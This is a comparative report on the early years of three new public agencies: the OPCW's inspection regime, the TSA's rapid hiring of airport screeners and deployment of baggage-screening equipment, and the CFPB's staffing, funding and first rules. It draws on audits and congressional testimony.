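Members had also planned the first budget around 15,000 plants making ordinary organic chemicals, but governments declared 3,589. They had assumed 950 Schedule 2 plants, and governments declared 265. Some members attributed the gap to missing declarations, while others thought that governments had failed to identify all the firms that use the chemicals. The OPCW did not have enough data to tell which explanation was right.

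The secretariat had trouble handling the declarations it received. The computer system for storing them was in place when the convention entered into force in April 1997, but experts from five member states then audited its security and recommended improvements. The secretariat decided not to load any declaration data until it had made them, so staff spent the rest of the year working from paper and photocopying files. Planners had not allowed for this work when they set staff numbers, because they assumed the system would be running. The decision was sensible, since the files contained military and commercial secrets, but an earlier audit could have found the faults before any declarations arrived.

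Members also paid their contributions late. From May to August the OPCW needed about 5 million guilders a month for salaries, rent and other fixed costs, and had to set aside 11 million for the Preparatory Commission's obligations, so it postponed hiring and buying equipment. Most of the money arrived in the autumn, but by then the OPCW had too few personnel and procurement officers to spend it.

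The OPCW finished 1997 with 36.1 million guilders unspent from a budget of 88.8 million (about 45 million dollars), and more than half of the unspent money was in the inspectorate's budget. Poor forecasts caused part of the surplus, because nobody had costed inspections like these before. Members eventually paid 85% of their 1997 dues, compared with the usual 70 to 75% at United Nations bodies, although 47 members paid nothing.

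### Why American chemical firms came later

Inspectors spent over three-quarters of their time in the United States but could not inspect its commercial chemical plants, because the American declaration of 29 May 1997 covered weapons and left those plants out. The United States had ratified the treaty, but the government also needed a national law to make private companies report their production and admit foreign inspectors, and Congress had not passed one.

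In May 1997 the Senate passed a bill to implement the convention. The House waited until November, then attached it to an unrelated bill imposing sanctions on Russian firms that helped Iran's missile programme. The Clinton administration wanted to tighten Russian export controls without sanctions, so the Senate delayed its vote on the combined bill. Congress enacted the Senate's version as part of Public Law 105-277 in October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention entered into force. The Congressional Research Service (2002) identifies that law as the authority for American compliance. Inspections of American industry could begin only after the government had used the law to collect declarations from firms.

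Because of the U.S. delay, several countries reportedly resisted pressure to speed up their own ratification, and Bustani complained to Leklem that "everybody expects the United States to set the example". The United States suspected Iran of having a stockpile and thought that India's declaration omitted work on nerve agents, but it was in a weak position to press either country while breaking the rules itself. After one year, Leklem counted a majority of members, including the United States, in "technical non-compliance".

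The law also limits what inspectors can do. The president may block a challenge inspection (one that a member state requests at a site in another), and inspectors may not send samples out of the country for analysis. Supporters of the convention lobbied to change these clauses because they feared that other countries would copy them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Administration officials told Leklem that the clauses would probably never be used.

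Many other governments were slower still. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) reported that seven years after the convention entered into force, fewer than 40% of members had adopted laws criminalizing the banned activities.

### The work up to 2003

A second group of trainees took much the same course from January to May 1998, and by the end of that year the OPCW had 205 inspectors. By the end of 2002 its inspectors had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 states. Weapons-related sites accounted for 62% of the inspections and 85% of the inspector days. The OPCW counts each new team that takes over at a destruction plant as a separate inspection, so the number of sites visited is much smaller. The table gives GAO's more detailed figures, which run to December 2003 and cover almost 1,600 inspections.

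| Type of site | Declared sites | Sites inspected | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former weapons factories | 61 | 63 | 298 |
| Weapons destruction plants | 39 | 26 | 376 |
| Weapons stores | 33 | 34 | 219 |
| Old and abandoned weapons | 57 | 44 | 72 |
| **All military sites** | **190** | **167** | **965** |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 27 | 34 | 123 |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 432 | 202 | 233 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 509 | 115 | 115 |
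| Other organic chemicals | 4,492 | 163 | 163 |
| **All industrial sites** | **5,460** | **514** | **634** |

In three rows the inspectors had visited more sites than members had declared, presumably because some sites were no longer on the list. The military sites they had not visited were either factories destroyed before 1997 or places with old or abandoned weapons.

Inspectors had been to 9% of the declared industrial sites, and to fewer than 4% of the plants making other organic chemicals. The convention neither requires a visit to every plant nor sets an annual number of inspections. But American and OPCW officials thought that some of these plants could be hiding banned work or could switch to making weapons. The OPCW estimated that fewer than 20% of them posed a serious risk, which would still be up to about 900 plants. It planned 70 inspections of plants making other organic chemicals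 in 2004. At that rate, its inspectors would need more than a decade to see 900, even if they visited no lower-risk plants.

### What happened when money ran short

The OPCW overspent its income by more than 2.8 million dollars in 2000, and in 2002 it faced a possible deficit of 5.2 million in a budget of about 54 million. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) attributed these problems to poor budgeting. The OPCW's projected income included dues from 30 members that had not paid for at least two years. It also overestimated reimbursements from countries with chemical weapons, which have to pay for inspections of their weapons sites. It had expected about 26 million dollars in reimbursements between 1997 and 2002 but had invoiced less than 16 million by early 2002. The United States and Russia often paid several years late. Staff costs also rose faster than the budget allowed.

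The OPCW froze hiring from 2000 to 2002, and the number of its inspectors fell from 205 at the end of 1998 to 173 in 2002. In 2001 it carried out 200 of 293 planned inspections, completing 125 of 161 at weapons sites (78%) but only 75 of 132 in industry (57%). It completed 85 of 132 industry inspections (64%) in 2002 and all 132 in 2003.

The OPCW cut industry inspections more than weapons inspections because of the convention's rules. Inspectors must be present whenever a destruction plant is running, and the possessor states repay about two-thirds of the cost. The OPCW pays for industry inspections from its general budget and can postpone them without breaking any deadline. Some of the shortfall in weapons inspections was unrelated to money, since destruction plants often started later than governments had forecast.

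In April 2002 the members voted Bustani out. The United States had accused him of mismanagement and of trying to interfere with the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq. The GAO team that visited The Hague the following month had hoped to review the whole organisation, but OPCW and State Department officials restricted its access. The team could not assess how the missed inspections had affected the convention, so its findings cover budgeting well but offer little evidence on whether the inspections worked.

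### Challenge inspections

The convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on that country's territory, declared or not, and the convention does not allow the country to refuse. The IAEA's counterpart is the special inspection.

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and December 2003, according to GAO. There appears to be no public record of a request since then, and the 2013 mission to Syria did not result from one.

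In 2001 the State Department judged that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not declared the full extent of their chemical weapons programmes. In the first year the United States was poorly placed to request a challenge inspection because it had not passed its own implementing law, but this obstacle weakened once Congress did so. The risk of embarrassment may also have deterred governments, since a requesting state has to name the site and the inspectors may find nothing there.

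The OPCW said in 2003 that it could send a team at short notice. It had set aside equipment that it could prepare within 24 hours, and had rehearsed a challenge inspection in Brazil in 1999. Its own account also lists weaknesses. Some of the specially trained staff had left. Only 79 of the 147 members had supplied the standing clearance number that the OPCW would need to fly a team in on its own aircraft. In one trial, a sample sat at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months. A later rehearsal, in January and February 2003, got samples to two laboratories and back, but took longer than the 20 days the OPCW had hoped for. Members had still not agreed on procedures for challenge inspections when they first met in 1997, and by the end of 2002 they had not agreed on rules for protecting samples sent abroad.

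Albania is the closest case to a test of whether the OPCW would learn of a hidden stockpile. It was a member by the end of 1997 but did not declare its chemical weapons until 2003. The OPCW could not search for them through routine inspections, and no other member had asked it to look.

### Milestone dates

The OPCW's short ramp-up times exclude the preparation before its legal start. Its first inspections came less than ten weeks after that start, but almost four and a half years after governments signed the convention. The table uses the Director-General's first day in office as the opening date. It lists full coverage separately for weapons sites and industry because the OPCW achieved it for only one of them.

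| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 29 April 1997: the convention enters into force | – |
| Opening | 13 May 1997: the first Director-General takes office | 2 weeks |
| First output | June 1997: first inspections, at American destruction plants | 1 to 2 months |
| Full coverage, weapons sites | By mid-February 1998, for sites that the original members had declared | 9 to 10 months |
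| Full coverage, industry | Not reached by December 2003, when inspectors had visited 514 of 5,460 declared sites | More than 6 years 8 months |
| Tested effectiveness | Not shown by December 2003: no member had requested a challenge inspection, and Albania's stockpile had come to light through its own declaration | More than 6 years 8 months |

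## The US Transportation Security Administration after 2001

Unlike the OPCW, which had four years to prepare before its treaty took effect, the TSA had no preparation period. President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The law gave the new agency one year to staff passenger checkpoints with federal employees at almost every commercial airport. It also required the agency to screen all checked bags for explosives by 31 December 2002. The TSA met the first deadline, at several times the planned cost, and met the second only in part. Auditors and undercover agents later tested the new screeners and found them poor at detecting weapons.

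Airlines had previously been responsible for screening, and most hired private firms to do it. *Aviation Security* (Rabkin, 2004), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports the results of the government's undercover tests. Screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that agents carried through checkpoints in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and did even worse in the late 1990s, when the tests became more realistic. GAO blamed low wages, poor training and rapid turnover, among other things.

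### Taking over the private contractors

The TSA started with 12 employees and had only about 15 in January 2002. On 17 February, 90 days after Bush signed the law, it took over responsibility for passenger screening at all commercial airports by hiring the 74 companies that already did the work for the airlines. The agency then formally covered every passenger checkpoint, but travellers passed the same screeners as before.

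The TSA signed these contracts before agreeing on prices, and the companies raised their rates. At one firm, a screener's hourly pay rose from $10 to $14, and the amount billed per hour rose from $14.91 to $28. These figures come from *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (Stefani, 2002), testimony by an auditor at the Transportation Department, which then included the TSA. Stefani's team visited two airports and saw almost no TSA staff monitoring the contractors. One contract employee arrived at 1:53 and signed in for 1:00.

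The department's inspector general, Kenneth Mead, later estimated that six of the firms would charge about $305 million more than they would have charged the airlines for the same hours. In *Aviation Security Costs, Transportation Security Administration* (2003), Mead put the total commitment to these interim contracts at more than $1 billion. The money kept the airports open while the TSA recruited its own workforce.

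### Hiring 44,000 screeners

Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, his deputy Michael Jackson and the TSA's first head, John Magaw, decided early that the agency would meet the November deadline under any circumstances, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep*. They concluded that their department lacked the staff to run the recruitment, so they gave the work to contractors. The law helped by exempting the TSA from the normal federal hiring rules.

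In February 2002 a small quasi-governmental body, the National Skills Standards Board, wrote the job descriptions and entrance tests for screeners in one month. A psychologist on the project said this work would normally take a public agency six months. On 25 February the TSA chose the testing company NCS Pearson to recruit 30,000 screeners over 32 weeks. It later hired the defence company Lockheed Martin to train them. The first federal screeners took over a checkpoint at Baltimore/Washington airport in May.

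Recruitment then stalled because Pearson could not plan its work until it knew which airports would switch to federal screeners and when. The TSA did not supply a schedule until 14 June, as it was still redesigning checkpoints and arguing with the White House budget office about how many people and machines each airport needed. This left Pearson about 13 weeks for work it had expected to spread over 32.

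| Date in 2002 | Passenger screeners on board |
|---|---|
| Mid-June | 1,248 |
| 13 July | 2,475 |
| 31 July | about 4,000 |
| 18 November | more than 44,000 |

In late July Stefani calculated that the TSA had to hire more than 7,600 passenger screeners a month to reach its target of 33,000. By the end of the month the required rate had risen to over 8,000, according to DOT OIG's *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2002), a summary of her next testimony. The agency hired an average of about 11,000 a month from then until the deadline.

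The TSA met its deadline for airport screeners by processing a very large number of applicants. Pearson held 89 job fairs in 56 cities and advertised online. By the deadline, 1.4 million people had applied (Goo 2002, *Agency Meets Deadline For Airport Screeners*, Washington Post), and the total eventually reached 1.7 million. Pearson's reviewers found 418,908 of them eligible for testing, and 328,051 completed the tests. Of these, 129,120 passed and 61,292 took jobs. Most of the others who passed went into a "ready pool", which the TSA could use to replace people who left.

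Applicants took three computer tests and an interview, and those who passed went straight on to physical and medical tests the same day. Pearson typically made its job offers on a Friday, and Lockheed began teaching the following Tuesday. New screeners had 44 hours in a classroom and 65 hours of supervised work at a checkpoint, slightly more than the legal minimum of 40 and 60. A week of lessons can prepare people for a job that follows set procedures, but an agency hiring technical reviewers needs people who already have years of expertise.

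The TSA's hiring process worked badly in big cities. The agency needed about 2,300 passenger screeners for New York's three main airports, but by 15 July, three weeks after the test centre opened, only 368 people had accepted jobs. The first phase of testing there eliminated 61% of applicants. Nationally, the TSA came to expect that a third of the people scheduled for testing would not turn up.

Training was sometimes chaotic too. Instructors for one New York class had a list of 127 names, but only 63 people came, and 21 of those were not on the list. Lockheed's contract did not require it to bring X-ray machines, so trainees practised on airport equipment at checkpoints that had closed for the night. Of the people with job offers, 2% failed the training. A TSA official credited the selection tests, but an undemanding course would also produce a low failure rate.

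### What the deadline cost

The TSA asked for bids before it knew how many people it needed, and told bidders to assume between 28,000 and 50,000. Between March and June, it doubled Pearson's hiring target from 30,000 to about 60,000, mainly by adding staff to screen checked bags. Pearson had expected to test 35,000 people and tested more than nine times as many. Pearson's contract grew from $104 million to $741 million.

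Pearson had planned to use its own test centres, but the TSA wanted a centre within two hours' drive of every airport, so Pearson set up about 150 temporary ones, mostly in hotels. One was at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, where Pearson billed about $1.7 million and the TSA hired 51 screeners. The resort had the fast data lines that the TSA required and was available for long enough, while most of the 13 hotels Pearson's agent considered were not available for long enough.

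*Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which took over the TSA in 2003, found no sign that anyone had compared the costs of the two approaches. Homeland Security officials said they made the change together with Pearson after the company's own centres failed to attract enough candidates in Baltimore. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* reported that government officials had been considering the change before they signed the contract and had imposed it before the Baltimore hiring. Pearson's president told Washington Technology that the company had "no blueprint" and "immovable deadlines" (*TSA screener work hits $700M*, 2003).

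Nobody at the TSA could control spending on the Pearson contract. When the agency signed it, the TSA had one contracting officer, who also handled several other large contracts. Pearson warned that it had exceeded its limit, and TSA managers told it to keep working without approved funds. The contracting officer formally changed the contract only on 6 September, after Pearson had opened many of the centres.

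Defence Department auditors later found that $298 million of Pearson's costs lacked adequate documentation, and said they could not give an opinion on the bill as a whole. The TSA settled in December 2004 for $741 million, $144 million less than Pearson had invoiced. The inspector general blamed the agency's poor planning for part of the cost increase but could not say how much, because hiring twice as many people would have cost more under any plan.

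Pearson's contract was one part of the TSA's costs. The agency's budget request for the 2002 financial year rose from $2.4 billion to $6.8 billion, and it spent over $5.8 billion. In August 2001, the airline industry had estimated its annual security costs at about $1 billion. Route Fifty's *TSA at odds with DHS IG over audit* (2006) reports that the inspector general also criticized a $1 billion information technology contract with Unisys, counting $834 million in costs. It adds that the department had spent some of that money on projects outside the contract.

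The rush also left the workforce badly distributed. Congress had limited the TSA to 45,000 permanent full-time staff, but at the end of 2002 it had about 66,000 employees. Some 28,000 of them were on temporary appointments, which the agency argued did not count toward the limit. Some airports had too many screeners and others too few, so in 2003 the TSA set out to cut 6,000 posts. Early in 2004, 11 of 15 large airports that GAO visited were nevertheless below their authorised numbers. *Aviation Security* (Berrick 2004), GAO testimony from that February, reports that managers sometimes could not release screeners for refresher training. Screeners were required to train for three hours a week, but those at these airports averaged three hours a month.

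The TSA also had background checks left to finish. It offered jobs to people who had passed an initial check, but the offers depended on further investigation. Pearson's personnel files did not meet federal standards, so in 2003 the agency paid two new contractors to review them all. Officials were also still carrying out checks that the government had ordered in October 2001 on about 750,000 airport and airline employees with access to secure areas. By late April 2002 federal agents had arrested or indicted more than 450 workers at 15 airports for using false social security numbers or being in the country illegally. *Aviation Security* (Dillingham 2002), GAO testimony from July 2002, listed the remaining checks among the TSA's unfinished tasks.

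The law made the TSA responsible for the security of all transport, including railways, ports, roads, public transit and pipelines, but its most urgent deadlines concerned airports. In July 2002 the agency had not taken full responsibility for any form of transport other than aviation. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2003) described it in January 2003 as only beginning to work on maritime and land transport security. In the meantime, other agencies did some of the work. For example, the Coast Guard assessed ports, and the Federal Transit Administration reviewed security at over 30 transit agencies.

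Even within aviation, the TSA did little to screen air cargo, which the law required without setting a deadline. Stefani had advised the agency in 2002 to keep to its basic legal duties while it was so stretched, so its narrow focus was partly sensible. But a year after the law passed, the TSA was doing only part of what the law required.

### Screening checked bags for explosives

The TSA needed machines as well as people to meet the second deadline, and it could not speed up the machines' manufacture and installation just by paying overtime. Before the attacks, airlines checked about 5% of bags for explosives. The TSA planned to use two kinds of equipment. Explosives detection systems scan a whole bag and cost up to $1 million each. Trace machines, which analyse residue from a bag's surface, are smaller and cheaper but need many more staff.

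The agency estimated that it needed 1,100 detection systems and 6,000 trace machines at 429 airports. On 12 June 2002 it had about 200 of each working, at 56 airports. Nearly 60% of the equipment in use in early July dated from before the attacks. The planned total was at least three times what all the world's airports had at the time.

One manufacturer had been making four or five detection systems a month and now had to average 138 a month. By 21 July the two manufacturers had delivered 90 of the 114 machines due by the end of June, and 29 of the 90 were working. Airports also needed space for the machines. Government Executive's *Aviation security agency challenged by explosive-detection deadline* (2002) reported that Mead had told Congress in February that the machines were too large for many lobbies and that the baggage areas might need extensive rebuilding. He concluded that the TSA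 could not install enough of them by December.

The TSA decided to put detection machines in airport lobbies first and move them into the baggage systems later. In June it hired Boeing, for about $508 million, to survey the airports, install the equipment and train the operators. Estimates from Dallas/Fort Worth airport put the cost of building detection systems into the baggage conveyors at $281 million and the number of screeners needed at 628. A lobby installation, mostly of trace machines, would cost only $67 million but need 1,444 screeners. The extra screeners would cost about $41 million a year, so the savings from the slower option would have covered its higher installation cost in just over five years.

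On 18 November, Mineta announced that the TSA had met its deadline for passenger screeners but conceded that it would miss the one for bags. Officials said 10 to 15 airports did not have enough space for the machines. Congress had already allowed other methods where equipment was unavailable, and that month's Homeland Security law let the TSA give airports up to another year to install it. Airports with extensions still had to check every bag by other means, such as hand searches and sniffer dogs.

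At the end of December the agency announced that it was meeting the deadline. TSA (2002) stated that it would check every bag, over 90% of them electronically, and that it had granted extensions to "a handful" of airports, which it would not name or count. One permitted method was to confirm that each bag's owner had boarded the plane. This may deter someone who wants to plant a bomb and stay behind, but it does not detect explosives and would not stop a suicide bomber.

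Mead judged in February 2003 that the TSA had met the deadline "for the most part". A week before the deadline, the agency had extended Boeing's contract to the end of 2003 because some airports would not be ready. Berrick reported that by February 2004, fourteen months after the deadline, every airport had equipment, but the TSA still could not use it to screen every bag as the law required, because it was short of screeners and some machines were broken or under maintenance.

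### Covert tests of the new screeners

The new workforce looked better than the old one by two indirect measures. Only about 15% of the former contract screeners who took the TSA's entrance tests passed, and staff turnover fell from an average of 105% a year to about 14%. Neither figure measures whether the new screeners found more weapons, which requires tests with hidden objects.

In the first half of 2002, when contractors still ran most checkpoints, undercover testers at 32 of the largest airports got fake guns, dynamite or bombs past screeners in almost a quarter of attempts. The TSA's internal affairs office began testing passenger checkpoints in September 2002 and had completed 1,095 tests by mid-January 2004. It began testing checked-bag screening only in January 2003, after the deadline had passed, and ran 192 tests in the first year. GAO testified publicly that the tests found weaknesses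 in both kinds of screening but did not give failure rates, so people outside the government could not compare the results with those from 2002. The results also do not represent airports nationwide.

The TSA's goal was for screeners to intercept every prohibited item. In a July 2003 study, the agency attributed their failure to do so to inadequate skills, low motivation and a poor working environment. In response, it planned more tests, better training for supervisors and a system that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray display to keep screeners alert.

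Congress had also provided for a comparison with private screeners. San Francisco, Kansas City, Rochester, Jackson Hole and Tupelo, one airport from each size category, kept private companies under a trial that started on 19 November 2002. The companies worked under new contracts and had to meet the federal standards for hiring, pay and training, so the trial could not show whether federal screeners outperformed the poorly paid workforce of 2001.

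The trial of private screening companies was a weak test even of public against private management, because the TSA decided how many screeners the companies could have, ran the centres that tested applicants and required the same procedures as at other airports. Rabkin reported in April 2004 that private and TSA screeners performed similarly in the limited covert tests. That month the department's inspector general described their performance as "about the same, which is to say, equally poorly" (DHS OIG 2004), and said this was unsurprising because the TSA controlled so much of the companies' hiring and training.

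The consultancy BearingPoint separately compared private and federal screeners for the TSA between December 2003 and March 2004. Private screeners did better at Kansas City and about as well at San Francisco, but there was too little data to judge the other three airports, according to The Washington Times (2004). BearingPoint's evaluation director told Congress that the trial's design "severely limits the opportunity for difference in the two models", FlightGlobal reported.

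At the same hearing Representative Peter DeFazio, the committee's senior Democrat, said the reports showed that passenger screening was no better than it had been 17 years earlier. He was probably referring to the 1987 tests, in which screeners missed 20% of objects. His claim is hard to verify without the failure rates, and the later tests used more realistic objects. NBC News' *Rush to secure homeland led to waste, abuse* reported that in March 2005 the inspector general noted "the lack of improvement" in passenger screeners' performance. The auditors' public findings therefore contain no evidence that the hiring drive had made screeners better at finding weapons by then.

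### Milestone dates

The table uses 17 February 2002 as the opening date because the TSA took over the screening contracts that day. It separates passengers, checked bags and other transport because the agency's progress differed so much among them.

| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 19 November 2001: Bush signs the founding law | – |
| Opening | 17 February 2002: the TSA takes over passenger screening, using the existing contractors | 3 months |
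| First output | May 2002: federal screeners take over at Baltimore/Washington airport | About 6 months |
| Full coverage, passengers | 19 November 2002: federal screeners are at work at all major airports except the five in the private trial, which the TSA supervises | 12 months |
| Full coverage, checked bags | Not reached by February 2004 if every bag must go through explosives detection equipment; the TSA claimed to check all bags by some method from 31 December 2002 | More than 2 years 2 months; 13 months by the TSA's measure |
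| Full coverage, other transport | Not reached by January 2003, when the TSA was only beginning work on ports and land transport | More than 13 months |
| Tested effectiveness | Not shown by March 2005, when the inspector general still saw no improvement in passenger screening | More than 3 years 3 months |

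## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after 2010

The CFPB had more time to prepare than the TSA. The Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, became law on 21 July 2010, and the bureau opened and took over its main powers on schedule exactly a year later. It had almost 500 staff and plenty of money, but no director, and without one it could not supervise payday lenders, mortgage companies or debt collectors. It began supervising some of these firms in January 2012 and issued its first mortgage rules in January 2013.

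### The designated transfer date

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the work of protecting borrowers and savers. Five supervised banks, savings associations or credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision. The other two were the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Dodd-Frank moved much of this work to the new bureau, which would write the rules, examine deposit-taking institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, and supervise "nonbanks", financial firms that do not take deposits.

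Congress let the Treasury Secretary choose the date the powers would move, between 180 days and 12 months after enactment, with a possible extension to 18 months. Secretary Timothy Geithner consulted the seven agencies and the White House budget office, and in September 2010 he chose 21 July 2011, the latest date possible without an extension. In the notice, the CFPB's *Designated Transfer Date* (2010), he wrote that the bureau needed a year to hire people and plan. Supervising nonbanks would take particular effort, because no federal agency had done it before.

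Geithner could have chosen a date in mid-January 2011, but the bureau had 58 employees at the end of December. He waited until July, and each month of waiting postponed the main mortgage rules by up to a month, because the law set their deadline relative to the transfer date.

The Treasury started preparing before the law passed. In May 2010 it commissioned a study of earlier federal mergers and start-ups, and by July its officials had drawn up a plan for setting up the bureau. Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor, led the work as a special adviser to Geithner. The Treasury lent the bureau its email and accounting services. The bureau planned to keep its bank examination records on a computer system borrowed from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Dodd-Frank abolished, until it could build its own.

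### Money from the Federal Reserve

The CFPB gets its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while most federal agencies depend on Congress to vote them money each year. The bureau's director decides how much it needs, up to a legal limit. In the 2011 financial year (October 2010 to September 2011), the limit was 10% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or $498 million.

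The CFPB received its first $18.4 million on 12 August 2010, 22 days after Obama signed the law creating it, according to the bureau's list of transfers. By the end of September 2011 it had received $180.2 million in six instalments. Its first director, Richard Cordray, told Congress that it had used only $123 million in the 2011 financial year (Cordray 2012, in *The Budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). Nine months into the 2013 financial year it had drawn $323.2 million of the $598 million available, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Bureau is Significantly Under Budget Thru 3Q FY 2013* (2013).

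The bureau could also have asked Congress for up to $200 million more, but it did not do so for 2012 or 2013. Lack of money therefore does not explain its delays, whereas the OPCW had to postpone hiring because its members paid late.

### Recruiting from the old agencies and outside

The bureau hired few people in its first months because it still had to build a personnel system. The law required it to match the Federal Reserve's pay and benefits, so it needed its own pay scale and a payroll. According to the CFPB's *Developing our human capital* (2011), these systems were working in February 2011, almost seven months after the law was enacted. Until then the bureau relied on a limited, short-term hiring authority.

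The figures up to September 2012 come from the bureau's own report, reproduced in GAO's *Financial Audit* (2012). The December 2012 figure is from the CFPB's *CFO update for the first quarter of fiscal year 2013* (2013), and the last figure is from Inside Mortgage Finance.

| End of | Staff |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | 58 |
| March 2011 | 128 |
| June 2011 | 214 |
| September 2011 | 663 |
| December 2011 | 757 |
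| March 2012 | 828 |
| June 2012 | 889 |
| September 2012 | 970 |
| December 2012 | 1,073 |
| June 2013 | 1,226 |

The staff tripled between June and September 2011, when employees from the old agencies arrived. Over the next year, the bureau added an average of 77 people a quarter. It had planned to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012 but did not reach that number until the first half of 2013.

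All seven agencies except the Federal Trade Commission were to transfer employees to the bureau within 90 days of the transfer date. The bureau agreed terms with each agency, asked who was interested and interviewed candidates. More than 1,300 people came forward. By 30 June 2011 the bureau had made offers to 349 of them, of whom 172 had accepted and others had not yet replied. About 200 had accepted by the transfer date. In October an outside audit, ASR Analytics' *Independent Performance Audit of CFPB Operations and Budget* (2011), counted 232 transferred staff.

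The bureau took over legal powers from seven agencies but had to recruit most of its people elsewhere. In the autumn of 2011, inherited staff made up only about a third of its workforce. New examiners received about two weeks of orientation and two weeks of practice on sample cases. That was probably enough for someone who had already examined banks, but a newcomer would have needed to learn much of the work on the job.

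### Readiness in mid-2011

Between April and July 2011, the inspectors general of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury examined whether the bureau was ready to open. Their *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) appeared on 15 July, six days before the transfer date. The bureau had filled 19 of its 35 assistant director posts and four of the six posts above them. It had no chief financial officer, chief information officer or head of its complaints centre. It also had no associate director for supervision and enforcement, although the managers of that division's four offices were at work.

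Other preparations were further along. The bureau had agreements to exchange information with every agency that was transferring powers to it and with bank and financial regulators in more than 30 states. It was analysing the old regulators' files to decide which institutions to examine first. Its core examination handbook was nearly complete on 1 July.

The complaints centre was to handle only credit card complaints at first, pass the rest to the existing regulators, and add other products over the following year. By February 2012 it was also handling mortgage complaints. In the 2012 financial year the bureau received more than 74,000 complaints, covering products from bank accounts to student loans.

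The inspectors general concluded that the bureau had appropriate plans and that its success would depend partly on carrying them out. They read planning documents and interviewed the bureau's officials but did not test its computer systems or internal controls. Their review is therefore good evidence that the bureau had thought about what it needed, but much weaker evidence that it was ready.

### The vacant directorship

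Dodd-Frank placed the bureau under a single director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Until a director took office, the Treasury Secretary could use the powers transferred from other agencies. He could issue rules under existing consumer laws, examine large banks, enforce those agencies' orders and take their place in lawsuits.

But the secretary could not use most of the bureau's new powers. According to the inspectors general, the bureau would generally need a director before it could:

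- prohibit unfair, deceptive or abusive practices under the new law;
- require firms to disclose the costs and risks of their products in new ways;
- make nonbanks file reports so that it could decide which of them to supervise;
- examine nonbanks, or set rules on the records they had to keep for examiners.

The vacancy mattered most for nonbanks. Federal examiners would check how large banks treated their customers, but not how mortgage companies offering the same loans did. The bureau still prepared to supervise nonbanks. It appointed a manager, collected data from state regulators and, in late June 2011, asked the public which firms it should treat as "larger participants" in markets other than mortgages, payday loans and private student loans.

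Obama nominated Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, in July 2011. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2011) records that the nomination was still before the Senate in mid-November. Senate Republicans, who wanted a commission to run the bureau instead of one director, blocked it in December. On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without the Senate's consent, using the president's power to fill posts during a Senate recess. The bureau launched its nonbank supervision programme the next day.

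The vacancy therefore delayed the programme for five and a half months after the bureau opened. Hiring and training examiners would probably have taken some of that time anyway. But the bureau announced the programme within a day of getting a director, so it had not been waiting to finish its plans.

Obama's use of the recess power was legally doubtful because the Senate had been holding short sessions every few days to prevent such appointments. He filled three seats on the National Labor Relations Board in the same way on the same day, and a company challenged one of that board's decisions. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* that the three appointments were invalid because a three-day break was too short to count as a recess.

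By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, on 16 July 2013. That August he ratified his actions as director since January 2012, and a federal appeals court accepted the ratification in 2016. The bureau's early work survived, but its director had served for 18 months under an appointment that firms could challenge in court.

### The first examinations, penalties and mortgage rules

The bureau could examine large banks from the day it opened, because it inherited that power from older agencies. The budget documents that Cordray gave Congress on 15 February 2012 list on-site examinations of the largest banks among the work it had already begun, so the first examination took place between 12 and 19 months after the law was enacted. The first edition of its examination manual came out in the 2012 financial year, at least ten weeks after the bureau opened.

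By the end of September 2012 the CFPB had also begun examining mortgage lenders, payday lenders and mortgage servicers, which collect payments on existing loans. The *Financial Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2012) describes this as the first federal programme to supervise nonbank providers of consumer finance. The report lists no examinations of debt collectors or credit reporting companies.

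The bureau announced its first enforcement action on 18 July 2012, three days before the law's second anniversary. Its examiners had found that call centres working for the card company Capital One were using deceptive tactics to sell customers extra products. A similar case against another card company, Discover, followed in September. Together the cases returned $350 million to 5.5 million customers and brought $74 million in penalties, according to GAO's copy of the bureau's accounts. The bureau worked with more experienced regulators on both cases, the OCC on Capital One and the FDIC on Discover.

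The first mortgage rules took longer, even though the bureau inherited a draft. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve had proposed requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay their loans, which many lenders had neglected to do before the 2008 crisis. The bureau took over the proposal, reopened it for comment and issued the final rule on 10 January 2013. This was almost two and a half years after the law and 11 days before the legal deadline, which was 18 months after the transfer date.

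The rule took effect on 10 January 2014, almost three and a half years after Obama signed the law. The bureau spent the first year preparing to open and almost 18 months finishing the rule, and lenders then had a year to change their procedures. Even established federal agencies often take years over a major rule, so the bureau's inexperience may account for little of the delay. But the bureau inherited a draft, and a new agency without one would have had to start at an earlier stage.

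### Audits of the new bureau

In April 2011 Congress required yearly audits of the bureau, including an independent audit of its operations and budget. ASR Analytics finished the first independent audit on 15 October 2011, 12 weeks after the bureau opened. The firm rated 102 aspects of the bureau's work against what it would expect of a new organisation. It rated 67 green, the top rating, and 24 yellow, meaning they partly met expectations. It rated none red and left 11 unrated.

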